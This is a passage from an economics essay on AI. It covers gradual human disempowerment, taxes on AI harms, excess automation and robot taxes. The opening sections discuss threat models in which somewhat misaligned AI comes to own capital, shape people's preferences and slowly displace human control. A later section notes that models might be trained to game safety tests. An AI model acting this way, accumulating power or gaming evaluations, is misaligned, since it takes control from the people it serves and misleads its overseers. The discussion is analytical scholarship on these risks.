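Critch described the same process between two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A cares more about efficiency, and its companies make A richer and stronger. The change is too gradual to prompt the leaders of A and B to stop it together. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer restrain the group, and B encourages a similar group of its own. Christiano asked why the efficient group would grow faster, given that people with other values can also invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to invest in or copy companies like the efficient group's. Christiano noted that this assumes those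 companies are already ahead.

One possible explanation is that they are willing to use AI that isn't properly aligned. Christiano considered this the usual alignment problem, not a separate danger. In his view, an AI is clearly misaligned if each of its decisions pleases the board but takes the company further from what the board really wants. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls can add up over very many decisions.

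Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments well before a catastrophe. The leading powers already regulate companies for much weaker reasons, have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons, and are few enough to negotiate. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually loosen control over their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power or system at about 3 per cent at most.

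Christiano's argument about saving is more convincing than Critch's. A modest difference in saving rates would not push people out of the economy, and a small tax would offset it. Critch's case is strongest where keeping control of AI means moving more slowly, but neither of them estimates how much more slowly.

### What happened to the landowners

Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, draws a parallel with European aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital, mainly land, and controlled politics. They seemed ideally placed to profit from industry because it needed enormous investment. But within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without a revolution.

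Millidge argues that industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners mostly because factories and railways earned more than farmland and could expand much faster. Spreading investments across the whole economy would have helped the landowners keep up, but much of the growth came from new companies that outsiders could not easily buy into. Outsiders cannot easily buy into many start-ups today either, and index funds hold mainly established companies.

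He also describes how AI systems could come to own capital. Suppose people own all the capital at first and lend it to independent AI agents. The lenders could capture the whole gain only if they knew in advance what each agent could earn and charged it exactly that. In a fast-changing economy they can't know this, so some agents keep a surplus, reinvest it and become owners themselves.

Readers of Millidge's essay raised two good objections. The first is that heirs of the nobility are still rich on average, so owning capital protected many families even though their class lost power. The second is that the landowners had no loyal experts to guide them into industry, whereas people with strongly aligned AI would have advisers as capable as any rival and devoted to their interests. One reader compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital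 also had that share of the industrialists and workers dedicated to enriching them.

### Disempowerment of everyone, or of most people?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, does not see why people as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent. Competition also does not require anyone to let AI own capital, since an owner can leave her AI to make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

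He instead expects economic power to become highly concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. A post-labour economy would then produce mainly for a few people. He guesses, in notes he calls very rough, that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson also tries to build the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and a large commercial advantage from using somewhat misaligned AI. People who profit from using it adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to see nothing wrong with an AI using resources for its own aims, and they prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. Others keep investing carefully, but they are a shrinking minority. He found this scenario more convincing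 than he had expected.

Kulveit replied that people may own wealth in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. Another reader pointed out that Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and that later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it, so British kings did not lose this power through quiet drift.

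Kulveit notes that economists' models usually treat people as the only consumers. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on goals of their own, that spending should arguably count as consumption too. Total consumption could then rise while people's own consumption stood still. He adds that AI might shape what people want, much as parents influence a five-year-old's tastes and beliefs, so even people's own spending might not show what they would have chosen for themselves.

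In another comment, Kulveit imagined a philanthropist who sets up a foundation, run entirely by AI, to advance science. It keeps its discoveries and reinvests its income. It does exactly what its founder asked, so it is not misaligned in the usual sense, but nobody receives its income. Alexander had earlier considered a similar charity, devoted to mathematics, and thought it would barely change the economy if it held only 0.1 per cent of the wealth.

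That depends on the foundation's share staying small. Suppose it starts with 0.1 per cent of all wealth and reinvests everything, while people own the rest and save half of their income. By the time people are 1,000 times richer, the foundation is a million times richer and owns about as much as they do. If people save 95 per cent, their wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10^57 before the foundation caught up, so in practice it never would. Many countries have long restricted trusts that last for ever, and requiring such foundations to pay out part of their wealth each year would slow their growth.

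Jedlička objects to all the gradual scenarios because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people who saw their influence slipping away would organise, and the conflict could slow, divert or reverse the adoption of AI. They might act long before the technology arrived, just as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. In Critch's story people do protest, but too late. They ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

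## Can taxes make automated firms pay for the harm they cause?

Taxes on harm are milder than shutting companies down, and governments could use them much earlier, while automated companies still respond to costs. But AI can do other kinds of harm besides generator smoke, and a tax works well against only some of them. AI can cause accidents, help criminals and fill the internet with falsehoods, and many researchers think future systems could kill everyone. Some economists also count the spending that laid-off workers cut back as a harm to other companies.

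### What a corrective tax needs

The generator is an easy case. A meter can record how long it runs, and economists can estimate the harm an hour of its smoke does to the neighbours. The operator can afford the tax, and an inspector can check the meter. A tax on an AI harm also needs an activity that officials can measure, an estimate of the harm from each additional unit of that activity, a payer with enough money, and enforcement.

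The taxed activity also has to rise and fall with the harm. Under a tax on tokens, the units of text or data that a model processes, a thousand tokens of invented medical advice would carry the same tax as a thousand tokens of a maths lesson. Such a tax looks convenient because AI companies already bill customers by the token, but it would make AI more expensive without making it more truthful.

Even counting tokens is difficult. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which favours token taxes, points out that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. AI companies can also misreport the count, because only they see the whole process. The paper proposes that the cloud companies whose computers run the models should check the count. If that failed, the tax would be a standard amount based on average use, with inspection of the model's internal workings as a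 last resort. The checks would be less independent where one company owned both the model and the computers.

### Power, water and smoke

Electricity and water meet these requirements best. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) matches a range of AI harms to possible taxes and notes that utilities already measure how much power and water data centres use. A charge per kilowatt-hour would also cover both training models and running them, whereas a tax on tokens sold to customers would miss most training. Virginia's legislators have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

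The right thing to charge for depends on the problem. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts, the utility builds enough capacity to supply it, and the data centre uses only 60. Other customers may then have to pay for the unused equipment. A tax on electricity use would not help, because the problem is unused capacity. Ohio's regulator instead makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. This data centre would pay for 85 megawatts.

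Faivre and Cen also count higher electricity prices for nearby residents as an external cost. But if prices rise only because more customers want power, the owners of power stations gain while residents lose, so the total loss is smaller than the residents' loss. Such price rises may be a good reason to compensate poorer households, but they are a weaker reason for a Pigouvian tax than smoke or grid costs that the data centre avoids paying.

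A single national rate would misprice water, since a gallon matters more in a desert than beside a large lake. Officials would also struggle to separate AI from other computing. A search engine uses electricity to produce results that may later help to train a model, and it is unclear whether that electricity counts as AI use. For pollution, the simplest approach is to ignore the distinction and charge the same for smoke from a data centre as for smoke from a hospital, since both harm the neighbours equally. Where a carbon tax already covers the emissions, a second tax on them would charge twice for the same harm.

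### Misuse, false information and discrimination

When a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, the harm depends on the criminal, the hospital's defences and the safeguards that the developer built in. A tax on AI use would apply equally to the break-in and to ordinary programming. The harm from false information is even harder to price, because it is spread over many people and depends on who believes the information.

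Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the dangers of large models, including misinformation and help with biological weapons, by taxing the exceptional profits of the companies that gain most. They acknowledge that such a tax would not put a price on any particular harm. A developer that made its model safer would pay the same rate as one that didn't. The tax could still pay for supervision, as fees on US tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. Another option is a lower rate for models that score well on safety tests, but companies might then train their models specifically to pass the tests.

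A charge on electricity use can reduce the harm it causes, because that harm grows with each hour of use. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can't take it back, so a tax on later use would come too late.

Faivre and Cen think privacy loss and discrimination are poorly suited to taxation, even if officials could measure them. Taxing discrimination would imply that a company may reject applicants because of their race as long as it pays the tax. Courts award money to victims of discrimination, but discrimination is still illegal.

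### A price or a limit?

Governments can also limit the quantity of a harmful activity, as O'Neill and colleagues propose for energy. If officials knew exactly what the activity was worth to companies, a tax and a limit could produce the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when they don't know.

Suppose a town wants its data centres to use no more than 100 megawatts and expects a charge of $50 per megawatt-hour to keep them there. Each extra dollar would cut demand by 2 megawatts. Suppose the companies then turn out to value power at $10 more per megawatt-hour than officials thought, so they use 120 megawatts. If every megawatt-hour does $50 of harm, 120 megawatts is the right amount, and a cap at 100 would have wasted $100 an hour by blocking useful computing. But if the local grid fails above 110 megawatts, the same charge causes a blackout that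 the cap would have prevented.

Weitzman's result can be written as a formula for the advantage of a price over a limit:

*σ²(b − h) / 2b²*

Here *b* is how fast the value of another unit falls as companies use more, *h* is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and *σ²* is the variance of officials' error about the value. The formula assumes that both rates are constant. In the town, *b* is $0.50 per megawatt, and errors of $10 in either direction make *σ²* equal to 100. If the harm per unit is constant, *h* is zero and the price is better than the limit by $100 an hour. If the harm from another unit rises by $1.50 with each megawatt, the limit is better by $200 an hour.

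A limit therefore suits harms that rise steeply past a threshold, as some AI dangers probably do. A model that can almost guide an amateur through making a deadly virus may do little harm, while a slightly better one could contribute to a pandemic. A price suits carbon dioxide better, because each extra tonne in a given year does about as much damage as the one before.

A tax can also work as a ban. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that takes all of a developer's revenue if the developer departs from the scale of release that the regulator wants.

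### When developers are more optimistic

Guerreiro and colleagues add a problem that Weitzman did not consider. Developers may expect less harm than regulators do. Suppose a company can earn $1 billion by releasing a system that might cause $10 billion of damage, and a tax will make it pay for any damage that occurs. The regulator thinks the chance of damage is 20 per cent, so it expects $2 billion of damage and would stop the release. The company thinks the chance is 5 per cent, so it expects to pay $500 million and goes ahead, even though it takes the tax seriously and has the money to pay.

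The regulator could instead charge for the expected damage in advance, using its own estimate. In this example, a $2 billion charge would prevent the release. But the regulator may want a small trial to find out how dangerous the system is, and a tax can't reliably set the size of that trial. At the same tax rate, a confident developer would give the system to more people than a worried one would. If the regulator adjusted the tax to developers' stated beliefs, developers could pay less by pretending to be worried.

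In the model, the best policy therefore limits the number of users during a trial and then either approves the system or withdraws it. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a voluntary version of this policy. The policy does better than a tax partly because they judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If an overly fearful regulator kept a useful medical system off the market, that would count as the right decision in the model.

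### Damage larger than the company

A company with $2 billion of assets wants to let its AI run chemical plants. There is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $5 billion. The company expects to earn $1 billion in the first year.

If the law makes the company pay after an accident, it can lose at most $3 billion, its assets plus the year's profit. A 10 per cent chance of that loss costs it $300 million on average, so it goes ahead. It will also underspend on safety. Suppose better controls cost $400 million and would cut the chance of an accident to 2 per cent. They would reduce the expected damage to the public by $4 billion but the company's own expected payment by only about $250 million, so it doesn't buy them.

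The company doesn't have $5 billion to pay the tax in advance. If the government insists on the money before the plants start up, the tax acts as a ban on any company that can't raise it, including those whose projects would do more good than harm. If the government collects the tax from revenue as it comes in, it can take at most the first year's $1 billion. The company may accept that loss to win customers and gather data worth $2 billion later.

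Guerreiro and colleagues find a similar pattern when they cap taxes at a developer's revenue. Liability imposed after harm occurs fails throughout. A tax charged in advance leads the developer to make the right decision about the final release but not about the trial, during which it also gains information it can use later. Limits on testing and release still work.

Governments could also require companies to buy insurance. An insurer with more money than the company would have a reason to demand better controls before selling a policy. But major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too.

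### Growth and the risk of extinction

No government could collect a tax on human extinction afterwards, so any charge has to come before the event. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to think about how large the harm is. Suppose each further year of using advanced AI raises people's consumption by a fraction *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

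*δv ≤ g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent risk, the cost is 6 per cent of consumption and the gain is 10, so people should continue. At a 2 per cent risk the cost is 12 per cent, and they should stop at once.

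As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. With a 1 per cent risk, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If well-being follows percentage changes in income, as in the example of Ana and Ben, that happens only after 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent.

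On that second assumption, even immediate and infinite wealth would justify a one-time risk of only about 7 per cent. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, a risk of up to 29 per cent becomes acceptable for fast growth without infinite wealth, because longer lives directly offset the chance of losing them. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent, so his results show which assumptions matter, not how dangerous AI is.

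A developer gains from faster growth, while other people bear almost all of the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an American life at $10 million, in line with US government practice. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans, which is more than the country produces in a year. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all would justify charging the developer $3.4 billion, and the charge would rise to $34 billion if the chance were one in 100,000. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to choose between these charges.

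The case for spending on safety is stronger, because it needs less precision. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. His main example assumes a 1 per cent extinction risk over ten years that spending could halve. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 per cent. But in a third of them the best level is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

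Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the proceeds on safety research. Governments can count chips much more easily than they can estimate the probability of extinction. But the tax would be the same for a chip used to forecast the weather as for one used to train a dangerous model. The tax could pay for research and slow AI development generally, but it would give developers little reason to choose a safer design.

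### What carbon pricing has achieved

Carbon pricing is the best-studied attempt to charge companies for harm. Some governments tax each tonne of emissions, while others issue a limited number of permits that companies can trade. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) pooled 80 studies of 21 schemes in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*. They found that introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4 per cent on average, compared with what they would otherwise have been. An earlier review by Jessica Green had concluded that these policies had little or no effect.

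That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues used only the studies large enough to detect an effect reliably, the average cut was 6.8 per cent, and the estimates for individual schemes ranged from 4 to 15 per cent. Nearly half of the studies had notable design weaknesses, but leaving those studies out barely changed the average.

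Companies therefore respond even to low carbon prices. The average price of a tonne of emissions over the periods studied, in 2010 dollars, was $20 in the European Union, $18 in British Columbia and $8 or less in the Chinese pilot schemes that researchers examined individually. Yet the estimated effects were larger in the Chinese pilots than in the other two. Differences in price did not explain why some schemes cut emissions more than others, so we can infer little from this evidence about what much higher prices would do.

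Most of these prices were far below the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, which the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 at about $190. Politics explains much of the gap. Voters and companies pay a carbon price immediately, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries or in the future. Australia repealed its carbon tax after two years, and France froze planned increases to its own after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. High prices are possible, since Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991 and charged about $100 a tonne over the period studied, but few governments have followed.

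AI taxes would face similar opposition. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies are rich and organised, while the people who would benefit from a tax are scattered. They also cite evidence that companies which lobby more tend to pay lower tax rates. Carbon is also unusually easy to tax, because officials can calculate emissions from the fuel companies burn, and a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. If governments have set carbon prices too low even with these advantages, they are unlikely to set accurate prices for misinformation or misuse.

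### Companies that react in seconds

The companies in the carbon studies had human managers, who might take years to replace a boiler after a tax changed. An automated company could react in seconds. If the charge on electricity rose whenever the grid relied on gas, software could move a training run from early evening to the middle of the night, or to a site with spare wind power. A correct price would then reduce harm faster and at lower cost than it does today. The price would also have to change quickly, because if every data centre switched on at two in the morning for a lower rate, they would create a new peak in demand.

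Automation would also speed up tax avoidance. Suppose a tax applies to any model whose training takes more than 100 units of computing. A company that needs 120 units could train two models on 60 each, have them work together and pay nothing, though the combined system might be just as dangerous. Tax advisers already look for such gaps, but an AI could test thousands of combinations of models, contracts and subsidiaries on the day the law was published.

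Faivre and Cen suggest that officials could rely on companies' own marketing instead of defining AI, so that a company marketing an "AI product" would pay the tax on all its data centres. This might work while companies are trying to impress investors and customers. It would work less well if they traded mostly with other automated companies, which could test a product instead of relying on its label. Electricity use is harder to disguise because the utility meters it, although a company could still avoid a tax on it by moving its computing to a country without one.

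## Do competing firms automate too much?

A worker who loses her job to AI has less to spend, so companies that had no part in the layoff lose sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) treat those lost sales as an externality and argue that competing firms automate more than is good even for their own shareholders. In their model, a tax on automation corrects this, but a universal basic income does not.

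### One firm's decision

Suppose seven firms make the same product, and each has 100 tasks to do. A worker costs $100 per task and an AI costs $30, and output is the same either way. The saving per automated task is

*s = w − c*,

where *w* is the wage and *c* is the cost of the AI, so here *s* is $70. Firms must also spend money fitting AI into their operations, and they start with the easiest tasks. The first costs about $1 to convert, the second $2, and so on up to $100 for the last.

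A laid-off worker recovers a fraction *η* of her lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on this industry's product. If *η* is 0.3 and *λ* is 0.5, she loses $70 of income and spends $35 less on the product. In general, each automated task costs the industry

*ℓ = λ(1 − η)w*

in sales. The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that laid her off loses only $5 of the $35. Its six rivals lose the other $30.

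Automating a task is therefore worth $65 to the firm before conversion costs, so the firm stops after the 65th task. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop after the 35th. With *N* firms and a conversion cost that rises to *k* for the last task, each firm automates a share *(s − ℓ/N)/k* of its tasks. The share that would maximise their combined profit is *(s − ℓ)/k*.

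An agreement to stop at 35 would not last. A firm that secretly went on to 65 would gain $450 and cost its rivals $150 each, or $900 in all. Every firm gains by going on to 65 whatever the others do, so they all do it. Each then earns about $160 more than it would with no automation, instead of the $610 or so more it would have earned if they had all stopped at 35. The workers at each firm together earned $10,000 before the layoffs and have $5,450 afterwards. They would have had $7,550 if the firms had stopped at 35.

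A Pigouvian tax of

*ℓ(1 − 1/N)*

per automated task charges each firm for what its rivals lose. In this example it is $30, and it brings every firm back to 35 tasks.

### Who gains from the tax?

Stopping at 35 is best for the owners, but workers still lose about a quarter of their income. In this example, a government that valued a dollar of workers' income only half as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation.

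Owners gain from the tax only if they get enough of the money back. The government collects $1,050 from each firm. If it keeps the money, owners are worse off than with no tax. It could return an equal sum to every firm, but displaced workers would get none of it. If it pays the money to displaced workers instead, they spend some of it on the product, so each layoff does less harm. The right tax then falls to $21, and firms automate about 45 tasks. Workers at each firm have about $7,770, far more than without the tax. The firm earns only about $80 more than with no automation, half of what it would earn untaxed.

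The gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist would stop at 35 tasks because it would bear the whole loss of sales, while firms in a very crowded industry would automate almost 70. Lower wages narrow the gap but don't close it. At a wage of $60, the seven firms would automate 27 tasks, when 9 would be best for them jointly.

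When AI is only slightly cheaper than workers, automation leaves owners worse off than before. Suppose an AI costs $80 per task and needs no conversion. Each firm saves $20 and loses only $5 of its own sales for each task it automates, so it automates everything. But when all seven firms do this, each loses $35 of sales per task and ends up $15 worse off. If AI is very cheap and easy to fit in, full automation also maximises the firms' combined profit, so there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. The tax is therefore a remedy for a partly automated economy. In a post-labour economy, it could still raise money, but it would no longer be needed to correct excess automation.

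Officials would also have to count automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, which would reveal a layoff more easily than a decision never to hire. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

### Why most other policies miss the decision

The table applies their formulas to the same seven firms.

| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Best for the firms jointly |
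|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| Basic income | 65 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| Retraining that doubles recovered pay to $60 | 67 | 50 |
| Workers own half of every firm | 64 | 35 |
| Four of the seven firms act together | 50 for those four, 65 for the rest | 35 |
| $30 tax per automated task | 35 | 35 |

A basic income goes to everyone, so it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether the firm automates 35 tasks or 65. The firm's best choice therefore stays the same. A basic income could even widen the gap slightly, because higher sales may attract more competitors.

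A profits tax of 30 per cent takes 30 per cent of the gain from automating a task, but it also offsets 30 per cent of the cost, so the choice that gives the highest profit before tax still gives the highest profit after tax. This assumes that firms can deduct their costs in full, as under the cash-flow tax on rents.

Retraining reduces the harm itself, because workers who find better jobs keep spending. If displaced workers recovered all their lost pay, firms would no longer automate too much. If their new jobs paid 20 per cent more than the old ones, each layoff would add to rivals' sales, and firms would automate too little. The correct policy would then be an automation subsidy of about $9 per task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely for now, since displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses.

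Giving workers shares helps less, because they spend only part of their dividends on this industry's product, and each firm still bears only part of the loss in sales that its automation causes.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objected in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the conclusion follows from how the model defines a basic income. The model treats it as a fixed addition to sales, so it can't affect what a laid-off worker does next. He argues that people with a secure income could retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise *η*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result does not cover every kind of basic income. But a basic income that raised recovered pay from $30 to $40 would help in the same way as retraining, and would shrink the gap only from 30 tasks to about 26.

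His deeper objection is that the harm comes from people losing their income along with their jobs, so governments should replace the income and let automation proceed. In the model, replacing all the lost income would remove the harm, and each firm would automate 70 tasks. But replacing the pay of 70 workers would cost $4,900 per firm, while automation would save the firm only $2,450 after conversion costs. Automation could pay for full income replacement only if it also increased output or if the workers found other productive jobs.

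In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) accepts an automation tax but would let companies avoid it by sharing their gains. They could pay displaced workers, move to a four-day week on full pay, or cut prices. Payments to displaced workers would directly reduce the harm in the model, but price cuts would not, since a firm that lowered its prices could take more sales from its rivals.

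### Is a lost sale a real loss?

The seven firms make 700 units whether people or machines do the work, and they sell all of them. When workers spend less, the price falls until buyers take all 700. If spending drops by a fifth, the price does too. The firms receive less money, but anyone who can still afford the product pays less for it. Part of the firms' loss is therefore a transfer to buyers, and higher electricity prices near data centres also transfer money from one group to another.

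*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, by the economist Brian Albrecht, responds to a similar scenario from the firm Citrini Research. Albrecht argues that falling prices naturally slow a spiral of layoffs and falling sales, because people buy more when prices are lower. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow prices to fall, but they measure success by profits and wages in dollars. They acknowledge that when AI also raises output, this measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

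A better test compares what the economy uses up with what it gains. Automating a task uses $30 worth of AI plus the cost of conversion, and it frees a worker's time. If she moves to other work worth $100, the first 70 tasks are worth automating, so firms that stop at 65 automate slightly too little. If her time is worth $65, only the first 35 are worth automating. If it is worth only $30, automation wastes resources from the first task, because the AI alone costs as much as the freed time is worth.

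Whether competing firms automate too much depends mainly on what displaced workers do next. A fall in sales is a real loss if it keeps those workers idle. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give two reasons why this might happen. Owners may spend their extra income on luxuries, which companies set up for the mass market can't quickly switch to making. Or owners may save the income, and nobody may want to borrow and spend the savings.

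### Where the owners' savings go

Money that owners save usually returns to the economy. If an owner puts $1,000 in a bank, the bank can lend it to a company that wants to build a warehouse, and the builders earn the $1,000. If owners want to save more than companies want to borrow, interest rates can fall until borrowing matches saving. Demand stays too low only if this adjustment fails.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds saving, investment and a central bank. In its model, workers spend all they earn, while rich owners value wealth for its own sake and save much of their income. Wages adjust slowly. In the main example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent and the amount the economy could produce by 10 per cent. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, actual output falls by about 7 per cent and workers'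 consumption by about 12 per cent. Companies don't invest more, because weak sales offset the incentive to buy better machines.

If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers consume less for a while but eventually more than before. Slowing automation would give up this gain, so Fornaro and Wolf prefer to support demand. They present the slump as a danger, not a forecast.

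Either inflation or the lower limit on interest rates could stop the central bank from supporting demand. Automation can reduce the need for workers before its productivity gains arrive, so keeping everyone employed may require wages to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut wages, so prices have to rise instead. Interest rates can't go far below zero, and once the investment boom ends, workers' weak spending may require a rate lower than the central bank can set. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. In their model, a charge on owners pays for the subsidy, which lowers the cost of hiring and gives workers more to spend. At full employment, however, the subsidy also crowds out some investment.

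This danger does not look close for the United States. In remarks on the Citrini scenario carried by Finviz, the economist MacDonell said that limited supply was holding the economy back more than weak demand was, and that the Federal Reserve had room to cut interest rates. High rates were still one explanation for weak hiring in November 2026, so the Fed probably has room now, though high inflation makes cuts harder. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that business investment overtook consumer spending as the main source of US growth in early 2026. They see this as consistent with strain on consumers, but it is also consistent with owners' savings returning to the economy as investment.

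Automation can harm people even when total demand is adequate. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which prices adjust freely and households save. In a scenario with large productivity gains, total consumption is 18 per cent higher with automation than without it, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 per cent less.

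In a harsher scenario, total consumption falls by about half. Much of that fall comes from assuming that automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up. If automation makes moving up easier instead, consumption falls by only 7 per cent at the same level of automation. Poor workers' losses are a reason for redistribution in both scenarios, but Bayraktar does not claim that firms automate too much in either.

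### When a temporary push could be enough

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that automating is profitable regardless of what other firms do. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies local service firms, such as accountants and design studios, for which this assumption may not hold. A firm with a human team has a fixed payroll but can charge more and rely less on AI. A firm that automates avoids the payroll but pays an AI company for each job.

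Suppose a firm's team costs $80,000 a year. After paying for AI, the firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales if it has the team and 70 cents if it doesn't. With sales of $450,000, it makes $325,000 with the team and $315,000 without it, so it keeps the team. If other local firms lay off their teams and this firm's sales fall to $350,000, it makes $235,000 with the team and $245,000 without it, so it automates too. Every firm would earn more if they all kept their teams, but once they have all automated, no firm gains by rehiring alone.

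A region can therefore settle at either outcome, depending partly on whether firms expect customers to return, which would give them a reason to rebuild their teams. The government could charge automated firms and pay the money to firms that keep their teams, as California makes carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments could end once the teams were back, because firms would then want to keep them. But if too few teams remained, rebuilding would cost more than it was worth, and Banerjee and Wang would let automation continue.

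Much of the region's loss comes from AI fees paid to a supplier elsewhere. A country that imports all its AI is in the same position, but a country with its own AI companies loses less because the fees are income for those companies.

### How much spending do layoffs destroy?

The value of 0.3 for *η* is only an illustration. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, which found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms still earned about 25 per cent less several years later. If displaced workers recover 75 per cent of their pay, the gap in the example shrinks from 30 tasks to 11, and the right tax falls from $30 to about $11. Workers could lose more than this if AI removed similar jobs everywhere at once.

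In the model, spending falls in proportion to income. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found smaller drops in US bank records. Everyday spending fell by about 6 per cent when people began to receive unemployment benefits, then by about 12 per cent when the benefits ran out. Short spells without work therefore reduce demand much less than lasting ones, and unemployment benefits limit the loss until they run out.

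Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries where many firms compete and AI is already capable, such as customer support. They accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale their argument requires. US profits per unit of output have recently jumped, which is the opposite of the pattern they describe. But rising profits don't rule out excessive automation. In the example with the $30 AI, every firm automates too much and still earns more than it did before automation.

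## Can taxes steer technology toward helping workers?

Companies choose what kinds of machines to buy and invent, as well as how many. A hospital could use AI to read scans without a radiologist, or to help nurses do work that once needed a doctor. Both uses might save the hospital the same amount, but only the second would make nurses more valuable to employers. A government could influence such choices by taxing machines that replace workers or subsidising those that workers use. Economists have a long-standing argument against doing this.

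### The case against taxing machines

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and buy but not the inputs that companies use, such as steel, software and robots. Suppose a factory pays a welder $40,000 a year, and a robot could do the same work for $30,000. If the factory replaced him, he could find another job paying $35,000, so the factory would gain $10,000 and he would lose $5,000. A government that took $7,000 from the factory's owners and gave it to the welder would leave both better off. A 50 per cent robot tax would raise the robot's price to $45,000, so the factory would keep the welder. The government would collect nothing, and society would lose the $5,000 net gain.

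Economists call this principle production efficiency. It means getting as much output as possible from the available resources and dealing with fairness through taxes on people. But in this example the government has to pay the welder without also paying an engineer who cuts her hours and earns $35,000. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government could tax each kind of work at its own rate, but real income taxes treat everyone with the same income alike. A robot tax can then be useful because it changes what people earn before tax, provided that robots affect some workers' pay more than others'. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that production efficiency still holds if workers are perfect substitutes for one another, because taxing machines then can't narrow pay gaps.

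The robot taxes in these models are charges on each robot a company buys. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that people often confuse these charges with taxes on profits.

### Workers who can't change occupation

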